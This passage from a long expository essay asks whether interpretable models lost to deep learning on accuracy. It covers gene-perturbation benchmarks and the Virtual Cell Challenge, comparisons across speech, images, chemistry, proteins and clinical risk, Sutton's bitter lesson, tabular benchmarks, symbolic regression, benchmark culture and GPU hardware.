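| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For gene 1, the formula gives 3.0 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 3.5, close to the measured value. The study's main measure of error was the L₂ distance (the square root of the summed squared errors) over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. For these three genes, the formula's error is √(0.1² + 0.7² + 0.6²) = 0.93. A second baseline, which always predicts no change from untreated cells, has an error of 2.18.

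All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The overall result was the same for other sets of genes and for Pearson delta, the correlation between predicted and measured changes. This score ignores whether a model's predicted changes are too large or too small overall.

The additive baseline assumes that the two genes don't interact, so it misses the interactions that make pairs interesting. In the table, the combined effect on gene 2 is smaller than the sum of the single effects, which biologists call buffering, and the effect on gene 3 is larger, which they call synergy. Norman's data contained 5,035 interactions out of a possible 124,000. None of the deep models found them better than the no-change baseline, which in effect predicts buffering wherever the single effects are strong. The deep models rarely predicted synergy, and even more rarely predicted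 it correctly. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same prediction regardless of which genes the experimenters had boosted.

### Genes that nobody has perturbed

In the second test, the models had to predict what happens when experimenters turn down a gene that was never a target in the training data. Addition can't help here, because there is no single effect to add. One baseline, b, predicts the average expression over all the training perturbations, whatever the target. The other is a linear model:

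Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is a table of expression values, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. G describes each measured gene by ten numbers that summarise how its expression varied across the training experiments. P holds the same ten numbers for each gene whose expression the experimenters reduced, and W is a 10 × 10 matrix of weights linking G and P. In effect, the model assumes that genes that respond alike also have similar effects when their expression is reduced.

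No deep model consistently beat either baseline on three datasets. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then replaced G in the linear model with the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned in pretraining. This model beat the average, but it didn't consistently beat the linear model that computed G from the training data. The best method was a linear model that took P from perturbation experiments on a different cell line. Pretraining on perturbed cells therefore helped more than pretraining on millions of mostly unperturbed cells, which added little.

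The researchers took some care to test the networks fairly. They asked the original developers to check their code, and they gave UCE part of the answer because it had no other way to represent a perturbation. But they used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and limited fine-tuning to three days. They also left scFoundation out of the second test because most of the genes it required were missing from the data.

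The networks had looked better in their developers' own tests partly because some of the models they were compared with were weak. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS on unseen single genes with a no-change baseline, a model that spreads effects linearly through an estimated gene network, and CPA, which was never meant for unseen genes. The linear model in scGPT's comparison appears to have predicted no change for any unseen gene. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), who work at Pfizer, wrote in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that foundation models had become the gold standard for this task, but they found a simple baseline that outperformed the best deep models.

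A field's adoption of deep learning is therefore weak evidence that it predicts better, unless someone has tested it against strong simple baselines. In chemistry, most pretrained networks similarly failed to beat a simple baseline, the ECFP fingerprint. Researchers can also have career reasons to publish a deep model.

### The dispute over metrics

Defenders of deep models replied that the metrics were at fault. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that common metrics reward a model for predicting the average response. Suppose every perturbation changes three genes by +2, −2 and +1, perhaps because the procedure stresses the cells, and one perturbation also raises a fourth gene by 1. For that perturbation, a model that always predicts the shared response gives (2, −2, 1, 0), while the true response is (2, −2, 1, 1). Its Pearson delta is 0.96, although it misses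 the only effect specific to that perturbation. Errors averaged over thousands of genes have a similar problem, since most genes hardly change.

One remedy is to give more weight to the genes that a perturbation affects. Another is to check each metric against a positive control, which is essentially a prediction made by resampling cells from the real experiment (Palla, *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*). A well-calibrated metric should give this near-perfect prediction a far better score than one that carries no information about the perturbation. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* applied this check to 13 metrics on 14 datasets and found that mean squared error and Pearson delta were often poorly calibrated. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep models beat the average, the no-change baseline and linear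 models, but they beat the additive baseline only in some cases.

This is a good answer to the second test in the 2025 study, where the average was a leading baseline, but a weaker answer to the first, where the additive formula gives a different prediction for every pair. A response shared by all perturbations should even make the formula less accurate, because the formula includes that response twice.

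Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) pointed out in a talk that weighted metrics also have a weakness, because scoring only the most affected genes leaves out all the negative examples. A model that wrongly predicts changes in hundreds of other genes would not be penalized. Huber and colleagues also suggested predicting outcomes that matter in themselves, such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract.

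Later benchmarks have not settled the question. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. The ranking depended on the metric and on how strong the perturbations were. PerturbNet, a deep model, was best at recovering which genes change. The fine-tuned foundation models again underestimated synergy. scGPT's predictions moved closer to the average the longer it trained, so the collapse that Mejia and colleagues describe is a fault of some models as well as of the metrics. *AmbiModBench* (2026) cites another source of inflated scores, which is using the same untreated cells to calculate both the predicted and the measured change. The cells' random errors then appear in both and make the two look alike. In October, *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*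 (2026) still found limited agreement on which kind of model is best.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute has run a public contest on this task since 2025. The first round used about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells in which experimenters had turned down 300 genes, one per cell. Entrants saw the results for some of the genes and predicted the rest. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all models did worse than the baseline on one of the three metrics, average error across all genes. The rules set no extra penalty for falling below the baseline, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics. They could raise their score on one of these by exaggerating their predictions.

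The winner, BioMap Research, found that networks alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines, so it combined a pretrained network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Third place went to a statistical method that combined measured responses from other cell lines. Turbine, a company that simulates cells, came 15th of 337 teams with a linear model. But a deep generative model from Altos Labs won a separate prize for the best average rank over seven metrics, a broader test that was harder to exploit.

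The 2026 round was more difficult. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that entrants received only untreated cells from each new cell line and a list of genes to turn down, though they could train on any other data they had. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the results from November:

| Place | Team | Score | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | 0.4399 | Statistical weighting of past experiments, including the company's own atlas of over 200 cell lines |
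| 2 | FlowState | 0.3348 | Separate prediction modules, built on 222 public datasets |
| 3 | X-team (Xaira Therapeutics) | 0.3263 | Foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, combined with measured responses and a statistical correction |

The top five teams all started from measured responses in other cell lines and adjusted them to the new one. Public data on K562 cells covered 277 of the 300 genes. The same approach had worked best for Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, though the 2026 entries were far more elaborate than a linear model. FlowState was two independent researchers with no laboratory and no pretrained foundation model, and it finished just ahead of a company with both. Illumina's data probably explain much of its much larger lead. Illumina (2026) credited the atlas in the headline of its announcement.

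The leading entries still predicted differences between cell types poorly. In Arc's analysis of the ten best models on the validation data, predicted responses to the same perturbation in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for measured responses. The models also predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation significantly altered 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award event that the models did not yet add much to a direct measurement in another cell line.

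The strongest evidence for a large network is *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 December. It presents a language model from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, trained on 564 million cell profiles. Because results vary when an experiment is repeated, the paper reports scores as a share of the signal that any model could recover. Across 32 settings with drugs, genes and immune signals, CellGemma recovered 49%, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. CellGemma starts from the average response, a baseline that earlier networks struggled to beat, and predicts only how each response deviates from it. The team also used it to choose drugs that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to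 attack. Some of these drugs worked in the laboratory, though their effects varied between cell lines.

CellGemma now clearly outperforms the baseline of predicting the average response. But it was compared with eight other methods that did not include the additive formula, even though some of the settings involved pairs of genes, so that formula remains the baseline that models need to outperform for pairs. For cell types that nobody has perturbed, the best results in a blind contest come from using statistical methods to transfer responses measured in other cell types.

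### How much a biologist can read from a linear baseline

The additive baseline is fully interpretable. Each term is a measurement from a real experiment. Biologists already define gene interactions as departures from this sum, so a large error identifies a pair of genes that interact. However, the formula gives no mechanism, so it doesn't explain why gene 3 in the example rose more than expected.

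The linear model for unseen genes is much harder to interpret and, though simple, is barely decomposable in Lipton's terms. Its grid W has only 100 weights, but they link summary numbers that each mix the behaviour of thousands of genes and have no biological names. A biologist can list the genes that contribute most to one of these numbers and guess at a shared function, as people do with units in a neural network.

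Methods that transfer measured responses fall in between, since a biologist can in principle trace a prediction to the experiments behind it, as with a protein model based on a known relative. FlowState, a two-person team, uses separate modules for the direction of each change, its size and the spread among individual cells. Team member Sina Khodaveisi said that this separation makes it easier for researchers to understand how the model reached a result.

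## Whether interpretability itself caused the losses

Interpretability was probably a minor cause of most of these losses. When deep learning took over speech recognition, image classification and the prediction of drug properties, it mostly displaced models that people already couldn't interpret. Hand-built models, interpretable or not, tended to fall behind models that learned from large amounts of relevant data. The best evidence on whether interpretability itself reduces accuracy comes from controlled comparisons on tabular data, where the effect depends heavily on the task.

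### The six cases side by side

The gaps below use different measures, so their sizes mean little from one row to the next.

| Case | What people could read | Accuracy gap at the switch | Data | Shared test | What survived in the winning systems | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Rules, then named states and a pronunciation dictionary | Words wrong: 27.4% with mixtures, 18.5% with a network | 309 hours of transcribed calls | Yes, from the 1970s | At first the Markov decoder and dictionary, later only frequency bands | Networks lead; phoneticians keep Markov models for timing sounds |
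| Images | Parts, springs and edge features | Top-5 error: 26.2% with Fisher vectors, 16.4% with AlexNet | 1.2 million labelled photographs | Yes, ImageNet and PASCAL VOC | Sliding filters | Networks lead; more readable designs lose up to about 5 points |
| Chemistry | Equations in measured quantities, values for fragments | R²: 0.36 with forests, 0.41 with networks | Often hundreds or thousands of molecules | Yes, from 2012 | Fingerprints and descriptors | Networks lead on ADMET; older methods compete on potency |
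| Proteins | Energy terms, couplings between positions | Correct contacts: 21% with a Potts model, 47% with a network | About 100,000 structures, billions of sequences | Yes, CASP from 1994 | Sequence alignments, covariation, geometry | Networks lead; physics remains for motion and energy |
| Clinical risk | Point scores, weights, curves | AUC: 0.77 with regression, 0.86 with a network; about 0.02 on a second dataset | Hundreds to hundreds of thousands of patients, in named columns | No single one | No general switch took place | Simple scores in daily use; tree ensembles and pretrained networks close together |
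| Gene perturbation | A sum of measured effects | None: the networks had larger errors | Millions of untreated cells, few perturbations | Yes, from 2025 | Average and measured responses | The sum is still the baseline for pairs of genes |

In the first three rows, both models were opaque. Gaussian mixtures, Fisher vectors and random forests had replaced more readable methods years earlier, and there is little good evidence on how much those changes improved accuracy. The speech tests of 1987 were hardly comparable, and chemists gave up Hansch equations more because their scope was narrow than because of their accuracy.

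The last three rows do compare a readable model with an opaque one. The readable model did clearly worse on proteins, worse by very different amounts on two sets of pneumonia patients, and better on pairs of genes.

### Four explanations

Perhaps readable models can't represent the relationships that hard tasks involve. If so, a more flexible form will close the gap, but more data and better features won't. The pneumonia models fit this prediction, because curves and pairwise grids did better than the straight lines of logistic regression. But the curves were still readable, so the older model's rigid form, rather than its readability, had limited it. The deformable part model is evidence against the explanation, since it matched a comparable neural detector once it used learned features, with its parts and springs unchanged.

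Protein contact prediction looks like a better example of limited expressiveness causing the loss, because a Potts model handles positions in pairs and can't represent the patterns that neighbouring contacts form. But some of the network's advantage must have come from also training on known structures, since the Potts model was fitted only to sequences.

How expressive a model can be also depends on how readable it has to be. A person can work through a model with a few dozen numbers, perhaps a few hundred. Telling 1,000 kinds of object apart in photographs almost certainly takes more than that, so no model for this task can be simulatable. It could still be decomposable, with many parts that each mean something, and none of the six cases rules that out.

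The losses may instead have come from building models by hand, because experts can't add knowledge as fast as data and computing power grow. If so, hand-built models should fall behind even when they are unreadable, and readable models that learn from data should keep up. Evidence from image and speech recognition supports both predictions. In image recognition, the Fisher vector was unreadable but relied on features that people had designed, and it lost to features that a network had learned. In speech recognition, the Markov models that beat phonetic rules in 1988 learned from data and were fairly readable.

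Results in chemistry and genetics limit this explanation. Networks pretrained on millions of molecules mostly failed to beat a molecular fingerprint designed by chemists, and pretraining on millions of untreated cells did little to improve predictions about perturbed ones. More data seems to help only when the data are relevant to the question. A network can learn little about toxicity from unlabelled molecules, whereas transcribed phone calls give a speech recogniser direct examples of its task.

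The type of input may matter too. A column of blood pressures is already meaningful, but a single pixel isn't, so useful features have to be built from many pixels, and networks do that better than people. If so, networks should have the largest advantage on images and sound and the smallest on tables, which is roughly what happened. Proteins don't fit this explanation well, since every amino acid has a name and well-known chemistry, yet deep learning won there by a huge margin. The useful quantity, the distance between two residues, appears nowhere in the sequence, but excluding protein sequences from "meaningful" inputs for that reason would leave only inputs that nearly answer the question already.

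Recent results on tabular data also weaken this account. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten entries on the TabArena leaderboard were all pretrained networks or automated systems that tune and combine many models. Simpler models may have had an advantage on tabular data partly because, until recently, nobody knew how to pretrain a network for it. Pretrained networks still have no clear lead on clinical tables.

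The remaining explanation is that institutions rewarded accuracy and gave no credit for readability. If so, readable models should disappear from research even where they are just as accurate, and survive where someone can demand reasons. Foundation models became the standard for predicting the effects of gene perturbations before anyone had shown that they beat simply adding up the effects of individual perturbations, and the ICH M7 guideline keeps rule-based models in use for assessing drug impurities. But rewards can't explain why AlexNet made so many fewer errors than its rivals on test photographs whose labels no entrant had seen. Rewards affect which models people build, publish and use, and therefore how much effort goes into each kind.

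The famous contests can't separate these explanations because too much changed at once. AlexNet differed from the Tokyo entry in its learned features, depth, training methods and use of graphics processors. The rule-based speech systems were readable, hand-built and short of data all at once. An experiment that changes only one thing is better evidence than any of these contests, and the part-model experiment, which changed only the features, comes closest.

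### The bitter lesson

The best-known case against hand-building is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that researchers treat computing power as fixed because it changes little during a single project. Under that assumption, they can improve a system only by putting more human knowledge into it. This works for a while, and researchers find it satisfying. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning, which can use any amount of it, eventually overtake the systems built on human knowledge.

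The argument is about rates of improvement, so a win for expert knowledge at any one date doesn't refute it. Suppose a knowledge-based system scores 80 and gains 1 point for every tenfold increase in computing, while a general method scores 60 and gains 6. With these invented numbers, the two systems draw level at 84 after four tenfold increases. If computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, the knowledge-based system leads for twenty years, and the general method leads from then on.

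Sutton also argues that the world is "irredeemably complex", so people shouldn't build in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry. This goes further than the argument from cheap computing. If no simple description of a domain is accurate, any accurate model of it will be complex and therefore harder to read, whether a person or an algorithm builds it.

The six cases support the general direction of Sutton's essay better than they support some of its history. The essay describes a DARPA speech competition in the 1970s that statistical methods won. But Harpy, the most successful system in that programme, used hand-written knowledge, though thorough search also helped it, as the essay would predict. Statistical methods did not win until the late 1980s.

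Chess, the opening example in Sutton's essay, is also less clear-cut than it looks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. But the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of them from chess experts. One feature, which Deep Blue's designers considered critical in the second game of the match, gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn of its own side if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone, as Sutton would expect. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, and complains that the "ultimately" in Sutton's claim could mean five years or a hundred.

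Several winning systems in the six cases were hybrids of this sort. Early neural speech recognisers kept the Markov decoder, and AlphaFold 2 kept sequence alignments and a geometry suited to protein chains. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who credited progress in protein folding to combining domain knowledge with machine learning. Rezende thinks the bitter lesson applies mainly where such knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That would explain why phonetics disappeared from speech recognition faster than evolution and geometry disappeared from protein prediction. But AlphaFold 3 removed some of the geometry and covered more kinds of molecule, so the domain knowledge in a hybrid may be temporary.

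In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that human ingenuity had only moved into the design of the networks. His main example was convolution, which people built into image networks so that they could recognize an object anywhere in the picture. He thought that learning this from data would require many orders of magnitude more computation. Later results weakened his objection. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, but better when trained on 300 million. DINOv3 is the same kind of network.

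Brooks was more persuasive when he argued that people also build in knowledge by deciding what a training set contains and what its labels record. The chemists did this kind of expert work when they noticed that a cluster of solubility values was really the upper limit of a laboratory test. Brooks also wanted people to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity and the budgets that only very large companies have.

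### Hand-built and readable are different things

Sutton's target is built-in knowledge, and the essay doesn't discuss whether people can read the result. The two properties often go together, since people tend to build what they understand, but the cases contain every combination:

| | People can read much of it | People can't read it |
|---|---|---|
| People designed it | Hearsay-II's rules, the CURB-65 score | Fisher vector features |
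| A program learned it from data | Additive curves, small decision trees, Potts couplings | AlexNet, random forests |

The bitter lesson, if right, counts against the models in the top row but not those in the bottom left. A GA2M, like a network, can take advantage of more patients and more computing. Its curves get more precise, and it can test more pairs of features. But its form cannot represent a pattern that involves three features at once.

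The failure of phonetic rules that linguists wrote by hand is only weak evidence against readable models learned from thousands of hours of speech, because hardly anyone tried to build such a model, even after deep networks had learned to detect phonetic properties.

### Controlled comparisons on tables

A fair test gives readable and opaque models the same data and the same amount of tuning. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models, relatives of the GA2M, with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on tabular data, though this finding allows for a trade-off on some datasets.

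TabArena is a harder test, with 51 datasets that Erickson and colleagues picked by hand from 1,053. They tried 200 random settings for nearly every model. The developers of the explainable boosting machine, the descendant of the GA2M, chose its range of settings themselves. This readable model trails boosted trees overall, but Cheng and colleagues' separate Elo rankings for the two types of task differ a great deal. An untuned random forest scores 1,000 in both rankings.

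| Method | Predicting a category (38 datasets) | Predicting a number (13 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Ordinary neural network | 1,298 | 1,249 |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 435 |

These ratings imply that the readable model would beat CatBoost on about 36% of datasets when predicting a category, such as whether a borrower will default, but on only 11% when predicting a number. For categories, it also performs as well as an ordinary neural network trained from scratch, so its disadvantage against CatBoost there isn't simply due to lacking a network's flexibility. The results for predicting numbers are uncertain because they rest on 13 datasets and the readable model's true rating could be almost 200 points lower.

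The difference may arise because a yes-or-no outcome contains less detail about each case than a measured number, which leaves less for a flexible model to fit. Many quite different models then perform almost equally well. In this situation, Rudin expects the set of near-equal models, called the Rashomon set, to be large and to include a readable one.

TabArena may also understate how well readable models perform when someone designs features carefully. Erickson and colleagues gave every method the unmodified columns, and acknowledge that better features could change the ranking. A linear model stands to gain the most, since it can't construct a ratio or a threshold by itself. Rudin and colleagues call it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets, but they assume that an expert has prepared the data.

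The drawback of a readable model can also be longer training rather than lower accuracy. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real tabular datasets, in more than 700,000 training runs. Methods that search for the sparsest possible model took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The explainable boosting machine and programs that search for formulas did best at predicting numbers, while no method led consistently at predicting categories. The study included no opaque models, so it can't show how readability affects accuracy. Billa and colleagues also judged readability by measures such as tree size, and did not ask people to read the models.

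Results from smaller studies are mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but by a limited margin. Obster found that more readable methods tended to predict bicycle traffic in four cities less well. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data with a built-in sparse autoencoder, the tool Simon and Zou used to find concepts inside a protein model. The network beat standard readable models on nearly every dataset and matched XGBoost on two. However, its developers took the scores of several rival networks from other papers, which used different training procedures.

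Tabular data is the easy case for interpretable models, so a small loss of accuracy there doesn't imply a small loss elsewhere. Most of the image networks designed to be interpretable lost some accuracy, and there is even less controlled evidence for speech and protein structure.

### Formulas and programs that a search finds

Symbolic regression can produce an interpretable model without an expert knowing the formula beforehand. A program searches through mathematical formulas for one that fits the data, and a person can check the result.

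For example, a program might look for a formula that gives the time a planet takes to circle the sun (T, in years) from its average distance from the sun (a, in multiples of the Earth's distance). It typically starts with random formulas such as T = a + 2 or T = a × a. It scores each formula by its error, with a penalty for length, keeps the better ones, and makes new candidates by changing a symbol or swapping pieces between two formulas. Given only the Earth, Mars and Jupiter, it could arrive at T = a√a. The table compares this formula with the best straight line fitted to the same three planets.

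| Planet | a | True T | Straight line, 2.63a − 1.86 | Formula, a√a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 2.14 | 1.87 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 11.82 | 11.86 |
| Saturn (not used in the search) | 9.54 | 29.5 | 23.2 | 29.5 |

The line fits Jupiter's orbital period well but misses Saturn's by six years. The formula is Kepler's third law, which works for every planet. Here a better search improved accuracy, and the resulting formula is no harder to read than the line.

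Results on real data are good but less clear-cut. The first version of SRBench, the field's main benchmark, covered 252 problems in 2021. William La Cava and colleagues found that the best formula-searching programs predicted about as well as boosted trees, with far smaller models. In *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues nearly doubled the number of methods and began weighing accuracy against formula length and the energy used in the search. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) warns that the programs often fit noise, and that a short, accurate formula may still not be the equation that generated the data. A reader can therefore understand such a formula fully and still draw the wrong conclusion about nature from it.

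Neural networks can help find readable models. In 2020, Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network to predict how dark matter is concentrated, then used symbolic regression to replace the network's internal functions with formulas. The formulas predicted better than the network on data unlike the training data. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) presents a network that writes a formula directly from a table. It trained on tables of at most 1,024 rows and 11 columns, so it had to drop columns from four of the twelve real datasets in its main test. That limit is far below the thousands of columns a hospital record can have.

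Language models can also write equations. *SymbolicArena* (2026) lists LLM-SRBench, a benchmark of 240 equation-finding tasks designed for these models. The best system of early 2025 recovered the right equation just under a third of the time, though models have improved a great deal since.

The same idea works for computer programs. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, a language model proposes changes to a short program, a computer runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. One of its programs built a set of 512 points, no three in a line, in a type of eight-dimensional grid where the previous record was 496. Mathematicians who read another of the programs noticed a symmetry in it and used it to find still better results.

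In 2025 its successor, AlphaEvolve, used a neural network to write a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google could have deployed a deep reinforcement learning system instead, but chose the rule because it performed better and because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

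These successes come from problems whose solutions are short and can be scored quickly and automatically. The rules that language models wrote for scoring molecules did badly, but the researchers applied them as written instead of revising them over thousands of scored attempts. Such a search might improve the rules a lot for toxicity, where a single fragment can make a molecule toxic. It is less likely to produce a short program that recognises a fish from raw pixels, because such a program may not exist.

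## How benchmarks, money, hardware and software favoured deep learning

Deep learning also benefited from the way progress was measured and from the hardware, software and funding available. From the late 1980s, AI researchers increasingly ranked methods by accuracy alone. Graphics processors, designed for video games, happened to suit neural networks. Free software then helped spread deep learning to other fields, and large technology companies invested billions of dollars in it. These advantages help explain why so many researchers adopted deep learning, but only some of the advantages contributed to its lead in accuracy.

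### The common task framework

As late as the 1980s, DARPA had no reliable way to tell whether its AI grants were working. Its programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the research and relied partly on how nervous the speakers looked, according to a history commissioned by the agency and cited by Koch and Peterson. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Apart from the programme that produced Hearsay-II and Harpy, speech recognition got little money until the mid-1980s.

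In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager with a small budget, proposed a contest that would immediately show DARPA what it was getting for its money. Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives a larger role to Fred Jelinek of IBM, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* finds many of the same principles in Bill Highleyman's 1959 thesis on reading handwritten characters.

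Researchers came to call the arrangement the common task framework. An organiser runs a benchmark, keeps the test data secret and scores all the entries. In Sears's version, the winner got the grant and all entrants had to share their methods. One speech researcher complained that it was like being back in first grade, but the laboratories took part because money was scarce.

A single accuracy score leaves out how much data a method needs. Here are invented accuracies, in per cent, for two methods:

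| Training examples | Readable model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 84 | 82 |
| 100,000 | 86 | 93 |

Early machine learning papers often plotted all such results as a learning curve. Koch and Peterson find that tables of final scores have largely replaced these plots. Such a table would show only 86 and 93, so a hospital with 1,000 patients could not tell from the table that the readable model suits it better. Neither the curve nor the table shows whether anyone can understand the model.

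For about twenty years, theorists and peer reviewers also judged methods by standards other than accuracy rankings. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a theory of learning that required methods to work with a limited number of examples and limited computing time. Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory linked a model's accuracy on new cases to its simplicity. Readable decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s, before support vector machines took over in the mid-1990s. Ranking by accuracy therefore did not displace other kinds of model by itself.

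Organisers could have added a readability score, but they would have had trouble defining one. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who marks the answer, whereas people disagree about what makes a system interpretable and would have to agree on a standard first. SRBench uses the length of a formula, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to whether anybody understands it. A leaderboard needs a numerical score, while a regulator can set a requirement in words, as the OECD does when it asks for a mechanistic interpretation "if possible".

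### What happened to other kinds of model

To find out how the field narrowed, Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including retired symbolic AI researchers, DARPA managers and company scientists. They also analysed about 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for five approaches, estimated how fast new papers on each were appearing, and tested for significant changes in that rate.

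The number of papers on deep learning began rising rapidly in 2013, while the number on other approaches stayed roughly level. Because the field as a whole was growing exponentially, the other approaches' share fell. Koch and Peterson attribute part of this to career incentives. If a paper needs a record benchmark score to be published, the safest plan for a researcher is to slightly improve the current best method.

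*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the study, describes a feedback loop between benchmarks and large networks, which it calls a symbiosis. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks are good at. Reviewers can't easily judge an opaque network by studying how it works, so they rely more on benchmarks, which again favours large networks. The loss of other standards caused an open quarrel in 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech to compare deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun answered that avoiding a method because it lacks a theory is like looking for lost car keys under a street light.

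The paper counts are better evidence of when the change happened than of why. They also come from conferences where researchers present new methods, not from the wider literature in which Méndez Isla and colleagues found so much logistic regression. Support vector machines were among the approaches that stagnated, so the finding applies to everything other than deep learning, whether interpretable or not.

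### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks settled disputes that researchers had not settled by argument. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI, disagreed for decades about whether intelligence rests on logic, and neither had a test that could have persuaded the other. Linguists dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering" until the models outperformed hand-written rules in the contests of 1987 and 1988.

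There is also evidence that model rankings hold up outside the test that produced them. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that image models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a noisy web dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. When they retrained the main networks of the ImageNet years on it, they got the same ranking, though accuracies don't carry over from one dataset to another. These tests compared networks with one another, so they are weaker evidence of how networks compare with hand-designed features. The essay also expresses less confidence about language models, which train on so much of the internet that they may have already seen the test questions.

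Scientists in other fields want more of this kind of testing. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, propose a growing set of shared challenges for science and engineering, with several objectives instead of one. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends the framework because an impartial organiser who holds the test data can prevent many errors, but warns that fields which adopt the framework tend to fixate on one accuracy score. Gene perturbation is a good example of a field that needs such testing, because developers there had chosen their own comparisons.

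However, benchmark results can't predict which method will win later. Around 2000, support vector machines scored better than neural networks, and researchers moved to them. The LSTM, a network for sequences that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, attracted little notice for years and later ran voice assistants used by millions. Researchers also tried neural translation in 1997, but statistical systems stayed ahead until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues explain that an established method comes with years of tuned settings, tools and training recipes, and that researchers have to recreate most of these for a new method before it can compete. Benchmarks therefore favour the leading method, which for most of their history was not deep learning.

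### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. When a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units processes 1,000 examples at once, each unit multiplies every input by a weight, for a total of a billion multiplications. These involve only two million numbers (a million weights and a million inputs), so the processor can use each number 1,000 times after fetching it. No result in the layer depends on another, and the order of the operations is known in advance.

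A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of small arithmetic units that do the same calculation on different numbers at once. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores, which can follow complicated series of instructions but spend much of a large matrix multiplication waiting for memory. In 2009 Andrew Ng and colleagues reported in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that a GPU trained one type of deep network up to 70 times faster than a dual-core processor. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

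If a decision tree first tests whether a patient is over 65, the result determines whether it next tests blood pressure or temperature, and the threshold for that test is stored elsewhere in memory. A tree with ten levels needs ten comparisons, one after another, and uses each threshold once per patient. A GPU processes cases in groups and applies the same instruction to the whole group, so when patients in a group take different branches, some of the arithmetic units sit idle. Rule-based programs have the same problem, because each conclusion determines which rule to look up next.

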